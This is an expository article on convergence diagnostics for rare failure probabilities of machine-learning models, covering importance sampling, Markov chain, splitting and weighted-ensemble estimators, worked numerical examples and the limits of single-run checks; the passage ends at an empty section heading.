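# Convergence diagnostics for rare failure probabilities estimated by importance-sampled adversarial search

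## Estimating a rare failure rate by searching and reweighting

Rare-event estimation is the branch of statistics that deals with probabilities too small to measure by counting. Its methods were developed in fields such as queueing, finance, insurance and reliability engineering, and researchers now apply them to machine-learning models that fail once in a million or once in a billion uses. One approach starts with adversarial search, which deliberately looks for inputs or outputs on which a model misbehaves. The search gives a sampling distribution in which failures are common, and a correction factor converts the samples into an estimate of the failure rate in ordinary use. This procedure, called importance sampling, produces an estimate even if the search went badly. Convergence diagnostics check whether the estimate is close to the unknown true rate.

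Small failure rates matter because deployed models answer many queries. Angell, Singhal and colleagues point out in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) that a model answering a million queries a day, with a failure probability of one in a million, produces on average one harmful output a day. The Alignment Research Center's post *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* adds that a model receives many more inputs in deployment than in training, and that a shift in those inputs can make a once-rare failure common.

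### A rate over inputs and a rate over outputs

The failure probability, written μ, is the chance that a random draw x from a stated original distribution p counts as a failure. Let f(x) equal 1 when x is a failure and 0 otherwise. Then

μ = Σ p(x) f(x),

where the sum runs over every possible x. In practice f is often a classifier or another language model acting as judge. A judge that mislabels outputs changes the quantity under estimation, and no convergence check touches that error.

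Studies define x differently. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) use a random input: a string of tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes) drawn from a formally specified distribution, such as random hexadecimal characters or random English words. They estimate how often a small model's top-ranked next token is one particular target token. The model runs at temperature 0, so it always picks its top-ranked token and only the input is random. Their target tokens have probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵.

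*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) instead holds the prompt fixed and samples the model's output token by token, so μ is the probability that the model's output for that prompt is a failure. Angell and colleagues estimate the same kind of quantity and call it query-risk.

The two rates measure different things, and a test of one can miss the other. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, a safety-tuned model. When the model gave only its most predictable answer, it responded harmfully to 1.6% of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 answers per request, 74.0% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. The difference shows that many requests carry a small, nonzero risk that one answer per request does not reveal. Neither percentage is itself a query-risk, and the second would rise further with more samples.

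A low risk on one prompt is also weak evidence of low risk on similar prompts. Angell and colleagues estimated a harm probability of 5.0×10⁻¹² for one request to another model, Phi-4, and 1.5×10⁻³ for the most harmful of 25 rewordings. Both figures are importance-sampling estimates, and the lower one is too small to confirm by sampling outputs directly and counting failures. The failure rate in deployment is the average query-risk over the prompts users send, and for that rate x is a prompt and output together. The mathematics below is the same for all three choices of x, provided that p is explicit.

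An attack success rate is the share of an attacker's attempts, or of an attacker's chosen targets, that end in a failure. It is neither kind of rate described above, and it depends on how good the search is and how long it runs. A search that breaks a model on 90 of 100 requests shows that failing prompts exist, but as Yang and colleagues note of red teaming, finding an input that elicits a failure does not establish how often the failure occurs. Estimating that frequency from the failures found requires knowing how probable each failing case was under p, which is the information importance sampling uses.

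### The cost of counting

Naive sampling draws n cases from p and reports the fraction that fail. The variance of that fraction is μ(1−μ)/n. Taking the square root and dividing by μ gives the relative standard error, the typical size of the error as a share of the true value:

√((1−μ)/(nμ)) ≈ 1/√(nμ).

The expected number of failures is nμ, so 10% accuracy takes about 100 observed failures, however rare failures are. At μ = 10⁻⁹, that means about 10¹¹ samples, the figure Yang and colleagues also give. A cleverer analysis of the same counts can't avoid the need for this many samples. Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems*, show that if nμ shrinks towards zero, then for any chosen percentage below 100, the probability that the estimate misses μ by more than that percentage tends to one.

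With too few samples, the estimate is almost always zero, and as Wu and Hilton observe, a zero estimate cannot distinguish a failure probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰. It can still help bound the probability from above. If the failure probability is μ, the chance of seeing no failures in n draws is about e^(−nμ), which falls to 5% when nμ = 3. Seeing no failures in a million draws is therefore evidence against rates above roughly 3×10⁻⁶. At that rate, a system used a billion times a day would still fail about 3,000 times a day.

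### Sampling from a different distribution

Importance sampling draws from a proposal q, a distribution built so that failures are common. Multiplying and dividing each term of the definition by q(x) leaves its value unchanged:

μ = Σ p(x) f(x) = Σ q(x) · [p(x)/q(x)] · f(x).

The right-hand side is an average over draws from q. Each failure counts for its importance weight, w(x) = p(x)/q(x), instead of counting for 1. A failure that the proposal makes a thousand times too common therefore counts for a thousandth. Given N independent draws x₁, …, x_N from q, the estimator is

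μ̂ = (1/N) Σ w(xᵢ) f(xᵢ).

Dividing by q(x) is valid only if q(x) > 0 wherever p(x)f(x) > 0. This support condition means that the proposal must be able to produce every failure that the original distribution can produce. If it cannot, the estimator converges to μ minus the probability of the missing failures. Harmless cases contribute nothing to the estimate, so q(x) may be 0 for them. Angell and colleagues require a stricter condition, that q be positive wherever p is positive. One way they meet it is by mixing the original model's next-token probabilities into the proposal's at every step.

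When the condition holds, the estimator is unbiased, meaning its average over all possible runs equals μ for any N, even N = 1.

The ideal proposal q is p restricted to the failures, q(x) = p(x)f(x)/μ. Every weight would then equal μ, so a single draw would give the answer. Nobody can build this proposal without already knowing μ, but a good proposal resembles it by raising the probability of every failure by about the same factor. Yang and colleagues call it under-coverage when a proposal gives some failures too little probability relative to what they have under p, which makes their weights unusually large. Raising the overall share of failures is harmless unless the increase is uneven, but an adversarial search, however it works, tends to favour the failures that are easiest to find.

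In the extreme case, the search finds no failures and the estimate is zero. ARC gives the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input. SHA-256 scrambles its input in a way designed to be hard to reverse, so finding an input that produces a given hash is infeasible, but we can still work out the probability of that hash by treating the output as random.

### An example with two routes to failure

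Suppose a model has two failure routes, where a route is a group of failing cases that a search can find or miss as a whole (statisticians call it a mode). Route A consists of garbled prompts that a search finds easily, and route B consists of ordinary-looking requests that the same search almost never reaches. In ordinary use, B is nine times as common as A, and the total failure probability is μ = 10⁻⁵. For simplicity, every case within a route has the same weight.

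| | Route A | Route B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability under the original distribution p | 10⁻⁶ | 9×10⁻⁶ |
| Probability under the proposal q | 0.5 | 10⁻⁵ |
| Importance weight p/q | 2×10⁻⁶ | 0.9 |
| Expected draws in a run of N = 1,000 | 500 | 0.01 |

The remaining half of the proposal's probability goes to harmless cases. The support condition holds, and q makes B slightly more likely than p does, but it makes A 500,000 times more likely. Route B is under-covered because it accounts for 90% of failures drawn from p but only about 0.002% of those drawn from q.

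The chance that 1,000 draws all miss B is (1 − 10⁻⁵)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 99%. Such a run contains about 500 failures from A, each with weight 2×10⁻⁶, so its estimate is 500 × 2×10⁻⁶ / 1,000 = 10⁻⁶, which is ten times too low. In nearly all the other runs, B turns up once and adds 0.9/1,000, so the estimate is about 9×10⁻⁴, ninety times too high. The expected contribution of A is 10⁻⁶ and that of B is 0.01 × 9×10⁻⁴ = 9×10⁻⁶. These sum to 10⁻⁵, so the average estimate over all runs equals the true failure rate.

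If all 1,000 draws land in A, the estimate is 2×10⁻⁶, and a single draw from B raises it to at least 9×10⁻⁴. The true value lies between these two figures, so no single run of this size can produce it. The estimator is still unbiased because unbiasedness concerns the average over all possible estimates, and here a few very large estimates balance many small ones.

The search also barely improves accuracy. Calculated from the known probabilities, the estimator's relative standard error at N = 1,000 is 9, compared with 10 for naive sampling. Reducing it to 10% takes 8.1 million draws from this proposal, or 10 million from p. But importance sampling's error is harder to notice. A naive run of 1,000 draws usually returns zero, which is clearly uninformative, while the importance-sampling run returns 10⁻⁶ from 500 observed failures, so its estimate looks well supported.

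Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The Sample Size Required in Importance Sampling*, show that estimating the probability of a rare event takes roughly e^L draws, where L is the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of mismatch between two distributions) between the distribution of failures under p and the proposal. With far fewer draws, under mild conditions, the estimate is probably too low. In the example, L = 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) + 0.9 ln(0.9/10⁻⁵) ≈ 10.1, so e^L is about 24,000 and a run of 1,000 is far too short. Even 24,000 draws would miss B nearly four times in five. The threshold is sharp only when the logarithms of the weights cluster around one value, and here they take two widely separated values.

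Runs typically underestimate the failure rate because most of them miss any route to failure that the search under-covers. A few runs overestimate the rate by a large amount, which balances the average. Underestimation is also more dangerous, since people tend to recheck a rate that looks too high, but a low one can create what Yang and colleagues call "false reassurance" and lead them to approve an unsafe system.

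### What a diagnostic has to decide

A convergence diagnostic is a rule for deciding whether an estimate is close enough to its target. For rare events, closeness has to be measured relative to the true value, because an estimate of zero is useless even though it is within 10⁻⁵ of the truth in the example. Arief and colleagues require P(|μ̂ − μ| > εμ) ≤ δ, which means that the estimate should miss the true value μ by more than a fraction ε of μ with probability at most δ, say 5%. This condition depends on μ, which is unknown, so a diagnostic has to use something observable, such as the spread of the weights or the agreement between repeated runs.

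Chatterjee and Diaconis argue that a useful criterion must be both necessary and sufficient for convergence, so that good estimates pass and bad ones fail. Rejecting a good estimate wastes some sampling, whereas a false pass leaves a badly wrong estimate undetected. The typical run in the example could easily produce a false pass. It contains about 500 failures with identical weights, and the scatter among its samples suggests an error of around 3%, but the estimate is low by a factor of ten.

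Arief and colleagues prove a version of this result for a textbook case in which X follows the standard normal distribution and a failure occurs when X ≥ γ or X ≤ −kγ. The proposal is a normal distribution centred on γ, a natural choice for someone who knows only about the upper region. With γ = 5 and k = 0.9, the upper region has probability 2.9×10⁻⁷ and the lower one 3.4×10⁻⁶, for a total of about 3.7×10⁻⁶. The proposal satisfies the support condition because a normal density is positive everywhere, but the chance that a draw from it lands in the lower region is about 10⁻²¹. Any run that a computer could finish will therefore settle near 2.9×10⁻⁷, about thirteen times too low. Arief and colleagues also show that the ratio of sample variance to squared sample mean, a common measure of precision, stays modest with high probability as γ grows, so the run looks as though it has converged.

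## How different search methods produce an estimate, and what must converge in each

An ordinary adversarial attack returns failures but not the probability of returning each one. Suppose a search starts from random text, changes one token at a time, keeps the changes that raise some score and stops at the first failure. The probability that it ends at a particular input x is a sum over every path of edits leading to x, which nobody can compute. Without that sum there is no q(x) to divide by, so the failures have no importance weights. If this search returned 500 failures from route A of the two-route example, they would be as compatible with a route probability of 10⁻³ as with one of 10⁻¹².

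Knowing p(x) alone gives only a weak lower bound on μ, found by adding up the probabilities of all the distinct failures. For example, a string of 33 characters drawn uniformly from a set of sixteen has a probability of about 10⁻⁴⁰, so a million distinct failures would prove only that μ is at least about 10⁻³⁴.

Wu and Hilton observe that any red-teaming method can become an importance sampling method if one can compute the ratios p(x)/q(x). Some of the estimators below meet that condition by construction, one meets it up to an unknown constant, and others don't use the ratios. Different quantities must therefore converge before each kind of estimate can be trusted.

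### Independent draws from a known proposal

In the simplest design, the analyst can both draw from the proposal and calculate the probability of each draw. Wu and Hilton's Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) applies to input distributions whose tokens are independent of one another, so that p(x) = p₁(x₁)⋯p_k(x_k). The proposal keeps this form and changes the probabilities at each position:

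qᵢ(xᵢ) ∝ pᵢ(xᵢ) · exp(sᵢ(xᵢ)/T).

Here sᵢ(xᵢ) is a linear approximation, computed from the model's gradient, of how much token xᵢ at position i raises the model's score for the target output, averaged over inputs drawn from q. The temperature T controls how far the proposal departs from p, and a low T concentrates the proposal on the highest-scoring tokens.

Because s and q depend on each other, the method alternates between them. It begins with every score at zero, which makes the first proposal identical to p. It then draws a batch of 256 inputs, calculates an estimate from the batch, updates the scores, and repeats for 256 batches. The final estimate is the plain average of the batch estimates, so the first batch counts as much as any later one, even though it is drawn from p itself. A failure in that batch has weight 1 and adds 1/65,536, or 1.5×10⁻⁵, to the final estimate, which is more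 than any of the probabilities Wu and Hilton wanted to estimate. Far more often, the first batch contains no failures and lowers the average slightly.

A proposal that samples tokens independently also can't represent dependence between them. Wu and Hilton give the example of a target output that scores highly only when the last two tokens match. Suppose each of those tokens takes one of sixteen equally likely values and every match is a failure, so μ = 1/16. An independent proposal that gives every value equal probability produces matches no more often than p does. If it instead puts 90% of each position's probability on the same value, more than 81% of draws are matches, but nearly all of them are the same pair. A run of 300 draws then has about an 80% chance of containing no other match, in which case its estimate is roughly 1/256, one sixteenth of the true value.

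For rare outputs, the proposal can be another language model, because a language model supplies the probability of each token it generates. The importance weight of an output y with L tokens is a product of token-level ratios:

w(y) = ∏ p(y_ℓ | y₁…y_{ℓ−1}) / q(y_ℓ | y₁…y_{ℓ−1}), for ℓ = 1 to L.

The weight is a product of per-token ratios, so small discrepancies compound. Over 50 tokens, a ratio of 0.9 at every step gives a weight of 0.005, and a ratio of 1.1 gives 117.

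Angell and colleagues use an altered copy of the target model that produces harmful outputs more often. One way they limit the compounding of per-token probability ratios is to let the altered copy generate only the opening tokens and the original model generate the rest. Every ratio after the switch equals 1, so only the opening tokens can make the weights uneven.

Several settings define the proposal, including the switch point, the strength of the alteration, and the share of the original model mixed in. To choose them, Angell and colleagues drew trial outputs under randomly selected settings, then picked the settings that gave the highest weighted log-probability to the failures among those outputs, a technique known as the cross-entropy method. A failure route missing from the trial outputs doesn't affect the choice. They chose the settings using 10% of their 313 harmful requests and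 used the same proposal for all 313, with 1,000 draws per request. Each request has its own weighted average, so some averages may settle while others don't.

Yang and colleagues instead search over the model's parameters. Because the search has to work before it has found any failures, they guide it with a surrogate, a smooth score that tends to rise as failures become more likely. They also penalize divergence from the original model's token probabilities, and the method strengthens this penalty when the importance weights in a batch become too uneven. The surrogate needs to be high for every kind of failure, because the penalty can't bring back a kind that the surrogate misses. If the surrogate is also high for some harmless outputs, the search wastes draws on them.

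They also split the variance of the estimate into two parts:

Var(μ̂) = (μ²/N) · [(1 − r)/r + χ²/r].

In this formula, r is the share of proposal draws that are failures, and the chi-square term χ² measures how differently p and q divide probability among the failures. For failure routes with shares a under p and b under q, χ² equals Σ a²/b − 1. In the two-route example, r ≈ 0.5, so the scarcity term (1 − r)/r is about 1. The chi-square term is 0.1²/0.99998 + 0.9²/0.00002 − 1, or about 40,500, and dividing it by r gives about 81,000. Almost all of the error therefore comes from uneven coverage. A search that made every draw a failure but kept the same proportions between A and B would only halve the variance.

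In all these methods, the average of w(x)f(x) over the draws must converge. The search itself doesn't have to, because a proposal that is still changing gives valid estimates if each batch's weights are computed from the proposal that generated it. Nor is it enough for the search to converge, since the proposal may have stopped at route A.

### Markov chains on a tilted distribution

Wu and Hilton's other importance sampling method, Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling, allows the tokens to depend on one another. Its proposal tilts the original distribution by M(x), the model's score for the target output on the whole input:

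q(x) = p(x) · exp(M(x)/T) / Z, where Z = Σ p(x) · exp(M(x)/T).

The normalising constant Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. It is a sum over every possible input, and there are too many inputs to enumerate. There is also no direct way to sample from q.

A Markov chain solves the sampling problem by moving from one input to the next. At each step, the chain picks a random position in the current input x and uses the gradient to suggest a replacement token there, which gives a new input x′. It accepts x′ with probability min(1, R), where

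R = [q(x′) · φ(x | x′)] / [q(x) · φ(x′ | x)]

and φ(x′ | x) is the probability of suggesting x′ from x. If it rejects x′, it stays at x. Since Z appears in both q(x′) and q(x), it cancels, and the chain can run without it. Over a long enough run, the chain visits each input in proportion to q(x).

Wu and Hilton run 32 chains from starting points drawn from p. They discard the first 1,024 steps of each chain as burn-in, the period when the chain's position still depends on where it started, and keep the next 2,048. This gives 65,536 samples, but consecutive samples from a chain differ by at most one token, so they typically carry less information than the same number of independent draws.

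The constant returns in the importance weights, which are p(x)/q(x) = Z · exp(−M(x)/T). Wu and Hilton estimate it from the samples they already have. The average of exp(−M(x)/T) under q is exactly 1/Z, because q(x) · exp(−M(x)/T) = p(x)/Z and the p(x) sum to 1. Substituting this estimate of Z into the importance sampling formula gives

μ̂ = Σ exp(−M(xⱼ)/T) f(xⱼ) / Σ exp(−M(xⱼ)/T),

where both sums run over the recorded samples. The estimate is the share of the total weight that belongs to failures. It is generally biased in a finite run, because it is a ratio of two random quantities. It also makes harmless samples matter. An explicit proposal can ignore harmless cases, but here they supply nearly all of the denominator. If a chain visits nothing but failures, the formula returns 1, whatever the true rate is.

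Suppose that in the two-route example the tilt multiplies the probability of every failure by 100,000 and leaves the harmless cases unchanged. Before normalisation, the harmless cases total about 1, route A 0.1 and route B 0.9, so Z is about 2. A chain that mixes well, moving freely among all three groups, spends half its time on failures. In 1,000 samples, 500 failures with a weight of 10⁻⁵ each and 500 harmless cases with a weight of 1 each give an estimate of 0.005/500.005, or about 10⁻⁵, which is correct.

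A chain that never reaches B spends one-eleventh of its time in A. Out of 1,100 samples, 100 are failures and 1,000 are harmless, and the estimate is 0.001/1,000, or 10⁻⁶. This is the same tenfold underestimate as in the independent sampling run that missed B. The chain must therefore mix and the estimate of the constant must converge, and errors in the two can push the failure estimate in opposite directions. Wu and Hilton report that the choice of method for estimating the constant made little difference in practice and that most of the error came from other steps.

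Mixing is difficult when failure routes are far apart. A chain that changes one token at a time can move from one route to another only through the inputs between them, and it may never get there if the scores of those inputs don't rise towards the second route. Yang and colleagues identify a similar weakness in Dorman and colleagues' chains over complete outputs, where local changes make isolated routes hard to discover.

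### Multiplying conditional probabilities

Splitting methods break a rare event into a series of more common ones and multiply their probabilities. The idea dates from the 1950s, when researchers used it to study how particles pass through matter. In *Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting*, Cérou and Guyader (2014) warn that importance sampling can do worse than naive sampling when a rare event can happen by more than one likely route. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018) adapted splitting to neural networks, including image classifiers, in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*.

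The method needs a score s(x) that increases as an input gets closer to failure and reaches 0 when the input fails. For a rising series of levels L₁ < L₂ < … < L_K = 0,

μ = P(s ≥ L₁) × P(s ≥ L₂ | s ≥ L₁) × … × P(s ≥ 0 | s ≥ L_{K−1}).

Webb and colleagues' algorithm sets the levels as it goes. It draws N inputs from p, sorts them by score and sets L₁ to the lowest score in the top tenth. It discards the rest and copies those in the top tenth at random until there are N inputs again. Each copy then takes many Metropolis–Hastings steps, which reject any input that scores below L₁, so that the copies spread out over the region above L₁. The algorithm repeats these steps until the level reaches 0.

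With μ = 10⁻⁵, N = 10,000 and perfect sampling at every level, 1,000 inputs survive each round. The estimate is then

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 10⁻⁵.

Each factor has a relative variance of 0.9/(0.1 × 10,000) = 0.0009. For five factors these sum to 0.0045, which gives a relative standard error of about 7%. At μ = 10⁻⁹ there are nine factors, and the error rises only to 9%. With 1,000 steps per copy, one of the settings Webb and colleagues used, the nine-factor run takes about 80 million model evaluations, while naive sampling needs about 10¹¹ for the same accuracy.

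Cérou and Guyader explain that, for a given number of levels, equal factors are best in the ideal case. Dividing the same 10⁻⁵ into 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.001 would raise the error from 7% to 32%, almost entirely because of the last factor.

These figures assume that the algorithm explores every level fully. Suppose that in the two-route example scores rise steadily towards A, while inputs with ordinary scores surround the failures in B. The first 10,000 draws have only about a 9% chance of including an input from B. In the other 91% of runs, the population moves towards A, and its small steps can't cross the low-scoring region that separates it from B. Each of these runs passes through six levels with 1,000 survivors at each, giving an estimate of 0.1⁶ = 10⁻⁶. Every factor is precise, but only for the part of the level that the population occupies. If the first sample does include one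 input from B, copies of that input come to dominate the population and the estimate is about 10⁻⁴, ten times too high.

More steps per copy reduce the dependence between samples, and Webb and colleagues found that this improved their estimates. Keeping too large a share of the population at each level, they found, introduced bias. Their algorithm stops and reports zero if the running product falls below a preset floor. A reported zero therefore means that the algorithm's estimate would have been below the floor, but μ itself could still be above it.

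Splitting is harder to apply to text because text can't be changed in small continuous steps. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, therefore apply it to activations, the numbers a model computes internally. Their method, Gradient Activation Adaptive Multilevel Splitting (GA-AMLS), collects activations from ordinary inputs at the stage just before the model scores possible next tokens. It fits a heavy-tailed distribution to these activations and runs splitting on that distribution. The score is the target token's margin over the highest-scoring other token. Each move combines random noise with a push towards more typical activations, and is then accepted or rejected. The method can estimate a positive failure probability without finding any actual input that fails.

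This convenience introduces an error that more sampling can't remove, even if the run explores every level well, because the product converges to the failure probability under the fitted distribution instead of under p. Parulekar and Liu also note that the moves may mix too slowly and that some of the activations they reach may not correspond to any input. They traced their most severe underestimates to a poor fit in the tails, not slow mixing.

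### Reallocating effort among unfinished outputs

Liu, Didier and colleagues (*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, 2026) estimate the probability of rare outputs for a fixed prompt while sampling only from the original model. Their method keeps N unfinished outputs, or prefixes, each with an initial weight of 1/N. At several points during generation, it sorts the prefixes into bins by how likely they seem to end in failure, using either a score or the model's internal activations. It then gives every occupied bin about the same number of continuations. Within a bin, it selects prefixes in proportion to their weights and divides the bin's total weight equally among the selected copies. The final estimate is the total weight of the completed outputs that fail.

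Suppose that 98 of 100 prefixes look ordinary and two look promising. The ordinary bin has a total weight of 0.98 and the promising bin 0.02. After reallocation, each bin has 50 places, so each ordinary prefix has a weight of 0.0196 and each promising one 0.0004. If five of the promising prefixes go on to fail and none of the ordinary ones do, the estimate is 5 × 0.0004 = 0.002.

Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased for any choice of bins, though poor bins make it less precise. For large N, its variance depends on how much the chance of eventual failure differs between prefixes in the same bin, and on how much that chance changes before the next checkpoint. If prefixes that lead to route B look ordinary, they stay in the ordinary bin, which has shrunk from 98 places to 50, so the method explores that route less than naive sampling would. For the estimate to converge, the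 prefixes kept in each bin at every checkpoint must represent all the ways of failing that pass through that bin.

### Tuning and estimating on the same samples

Importance sampling is unbiased when the proposal is fixed before the samples are drawn. It can become biased if the same samples are used both to update the proposal and to compute the estimate. If ITGIS weighted a batch using a proposal q already updated on that batch, the failures in it would be more probable under q, so their weights p(x)/q(x) would shrink and the estimate would fall. Wu and Hilton avoid this by weighting each batch with the proposal that generated it.

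Choosing between proposals can cause a similar bias. Suppose an analyst has two candidates, both with the same poor coverage of route B as in the two-route example, takes 1,000 draws from each, and reports the estimate whose weights vary less. A run that includes a draw from B has at least one enormous weight, so the analyst rejects it if the other run has no draw from B. A draw from B therefore affects the result only if both runs contain one, which happens about once in 10,000 attempts. The reported estimate averages about 1.1×10⁻⁶, whereas either run on its own would average 10⁻⁵.

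The remedy is to freeze the proposal after tuning and estimate from fresh samples. Yang and colleagues draw new outputs once training ends, and Angell and colleagues draw their 1,000 outputs per request after choosing the settings. Wu and Hilton tune the temperature on a separate set of more common target tokens. In the example, fresh samples remove the selection bias and bring the average back to 10⁻⁵, but they don't fix the under-coverage, so nearly every run still misses B.

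Adaptive splitting uses the same population to set each level and to estimate the fraction of samples above it. That fraction is set to one-tenth, so the estimate varies with the number of levels the run needs. Cérou and Guyader prove that, under regularity conditions, the estimate still converges to the true probability as the population size N grows, with the same precision as optimally placed fixed levels. To avoid reusing samples in a finite run, an analyst can take the levels from a pilot run, hold them fixed and start again with a new population.

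### Which checks apply to which estimator

Some checks, such as effective sample size (ESS) and Pareto k-hat, need importance weights. ESS is the number of equally weighted samples that would carry about the same information as the weighted ones, and Pareto k-hat estimates how heavy the upper tail of the weights is. R-hat needs several Markov chains because it compares the spread between chains with the spread within them. It is most informative when the chains' starting points are spread more widely than the distribution being sampled (overdispersed).

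Splitting and Weighted Ensemble require a different check within the run, which is to count the distinct early ancestors of the failures found. Both methods copy samples, so hundreds of failures may descend from one early ancestor and provide little more evidence than a single failure.

Other checks apply to every estimator. An overdispersion test shows whether separate estimates differ by more than their stated errors can explain. Known-value calibration tests the method on events whose probability is known independently. Comparing a search's results with failures found by other means can show whether the search missed a route to failure.

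| Estimator | What must settle | Checks within a run | Checks across runs or from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent draws from a known proposal (ITGIS; Angell and colleagues; Yang and colleagues) | The average of w(x)f(x) | ESS and Pareto k-hat of the failures' weights | Overdispersion test; known-value calibration; importance weight of a failure found elsewhere |
| Markov chains on a tilted distribution (Wu and Hilton) | The mixing of the chains and the normalising constant | ESS adjusted for correlation between steps; Pareto k-hat | R-hat from overdispersed starting points; overdispersion test on separate sets of chains; known-value calibration; whether the chains visit a route found elsewhere |
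| Splitting over score levels (Webb and colleagues; Parulekar and Liu) | Every conditional probability; for GA-AMLS, also the fit to real activations | Distinct ancestors; acceptance rate and correlation of the moves | Overdispersion test; known-value calibration; whether the final population includes a route found elsewhere |
| Weighted Ensemble (Liu and colleagues) | The representation of every bin at every checkpoint | Distinct ancestors of the failing outputs | Overdispersion test; known-value calibration; which bins the prefixes of a failure found elsewhere fall into |

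## What one run can measure about its own reliability

A single-run diagnostic is calculated from the same samples as the estimate. It takes almost no extra computation, so analysts usually try it first. The checks below apply to independent draws from a known proposal, and their numbers come from the typical run of the two-route example. In that run, the estimated failure probability is 10⁻⁶, but the true value is 10⁻⁵. The N = 1,000 draws include about 500 failures from route A, each with weight 2×10⁻⁶, and about 500 harmless cases. Harmless cases have nearly all of the probability under the original distribution but only half under the proposal, so if their weights are equal, each is about 2.

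### The standard error and the running estimate

The sample standard error measures how much the terms w(xᵢ)f(xᵢ) scatter around their average:

SE = √[ Σ (w(xᵢ)f(xᵢ) − μ̂)² / (N(N − 1)) ].

The relative standard error is large when a run contains few failures or when their weights are very uneven. In the typical run, half the terms are 2×10⁻⁶ and half are 0, so their standard deviation is 10⁻⁶. The standard error is therefore 10⁻⁶/√1,000, or about 3% of the estimate, and the usual 95% interval is 0.94×10⁻⁶ to 1.06×10⁻⁶. The true value is 285 standard errors above the estimate, and the relative standard error calculated from the known probabilities is 900%.

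About one run in a hundred contains a draw from B. In such a run, one term is 0.9 and the rest are tiny, so the standard error is about as large as the estimate, and an analyst would rightly distrust the result. The standard error is therefore useful for detecting the rare overestimates but not the common underestimates.

Choi and Glynn (2025), in *Logarithmic Accuracy in Importance Sampling via Large Deviations*, show that a sampler can produce many failures with moderate weights and a well-behaved sample variance before it reaches the most probable failures. They warn against the common rule of sampling until the squared relative standard error falls below a chosen level. For a target error of 10%, that level is 0.01, which a typical run reaches after about 100 draws.

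Many analysts also plot the running estimate, the value of μ̂ after each draw, and look for a plateau. The plot exposes occasional large weights, because each one makes the estimate jump. *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry, 2017) shows such jumps for an exponential target distribution three times as wide as its exponential proposal. Even this ordinary pair produces weights with infinite variance, and the running estimate still jumped after 100,000 draws.

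In the two-route example, the plot settles near 10⁻⁶ within a few hundred draws and stays there until the first draw from B, which occurs after 100,000 draws on average. If B first appears at draw 20,000, the estimate jumps to 4.6×10⁻⁵ and then declines slowly. The plateau before the jump shows only that the draws up to that point were similar.

### Checks that use every weight

The weights p(x)/q(x) of all sampled cases, including harmless ones, average 1 in the long run if the proposal q can produce everything that the original distribution p can, because Σ q(x) · p(x)/q(x) = Σ p(x) = 1. A clear departure from 1 often means the software computed a probability wrongly, for instance by sampling at one temperature and evaluating q(x) at another. It can also mean the sample is missing a few very large weights.

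Checking that the average weight is close to 1 is not useful when the proposal deliberately ignores harmless cases. Under the ideal proposal, every weight equals the failure probability μ, so the average is also μ. The check also doesn't help with Wu and Hilton's Markov chains, because their method estimates its unknown normalizing constant by setting the average weight to 1.

In the typical run, the average is (500 × 2 + 500 × 2×10⁻⁶)/1,000, or 1.00, with a standard error of about 0.03. Losing route B altogether would lower the expected average by 9×10⁻⁶, about 1/3,500 of that standard error. Detecting a shortfall that small would take more than 10¹⁰ draws.

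Effective sample size also has a version for the full batch:

ESS = (Σ w(xᵢ))² / Σ w(xᵢ)².

Dividing the effective sample size by N gives a ratio between 0 and 1, which is low when a few draws hold most of the total weight. A low ratio is a sign that the proposal as a whole has moved too far from the original distribution. The typical run has an effective sample size of 1,000²/(500 × 2²) = 500, a ratio of 0.5.

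More sampling would not change this result, because the long-run ratio is also 0.5. A draw from B has weight 0.9, less than the weight of a harmless case, so it barely affects the sum. Naive sampling has a perfect ratio of 1 but would find almost no failures. Yang and colleagues therefore use the full-batch ratio only early in training, to limit how far the proposal departs from the original model. Once failures make up 10% of a batch, they switch to a ratio computed from the failures alone.

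### Effective sample size among the failures

With K failures in the run, the ratio within the failure set is

(Σ f(xᵢ)w(xᵢ))² / (K · Σ f(xᵢ)w(xᵢ)²).

A diagnostic that stays the same when every failure's weight is multiplied by the same constant measures only how unevenly the proposal amplifies failures, regardless of how strongly it amplifies them overall. This unevenness causes under-coverage.

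In the typical run, all 500 failures have the same weight, so the ratio is exactly 1.0. Its long-run value is 1/(1 + χ²), where χ² is the measure of uneven coverage from Yang and colleagues' variance formula. In the example, χ² is about 40,500, so the long-run ratio is about 0.000025. At that ratio, 500 failures carry as much information as about 0.012 equally weighted ones.

The two terms of that formula also show where the missing error lies:

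| | From the typical run | From the known probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Scarcity of failures | 1 | 1 |
| Dispersion of weights among failures | 0 | about 81,000 |
| Relative standard error at N = 1,000 | 3% | 900% |

The run measures scarcity well because every draw, failing or not, helps estimate the share of draws that fail. Almost all of χ² comes from route B, which the proposal samples once in 100,000 draws.

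The same formula shows that two of these checks overlap. Writing ESS_f for the effective number of failures, which is K times the ratio, and ignoring the difference between N and N − 1,

(relative standard error)² = 1/ESS_f − 1/N.

In the typical run, the squared relative standard error is 1/500 − 1/1,000 = 0.001, so the relative standard error is about 3.2%. A small relative standard error and a high effective number of failures count as one piece of evidence, because for a given sample size each can be calculated from the other.

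Yang and colleagues illustrated the problem with a small discrete example in which the proposal was concentrated on one side of the failure region. Most batches missed the other side, and their estimates of χ² fell far below the true value. Estimates of the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, which averages over the failures the proposal favours, stayed close to the true value.

Despite its stability, this divergence can't be computed within the failure set without μ, because the original distribution of failures is p(x)f(x)/μ. In the two-route example the true divergence is 2.3, but replacing μ with the run's own estimate gives 0, since the proposal then appears to match the failures perfectly. The difference is the logarithm of 10, the factor by which the estimate is too low. Yang and colleagues avoid this problem in training by penalising the divergence between the complete distributions,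 which doesn't involve μ.

### The required sample size and the largest weight

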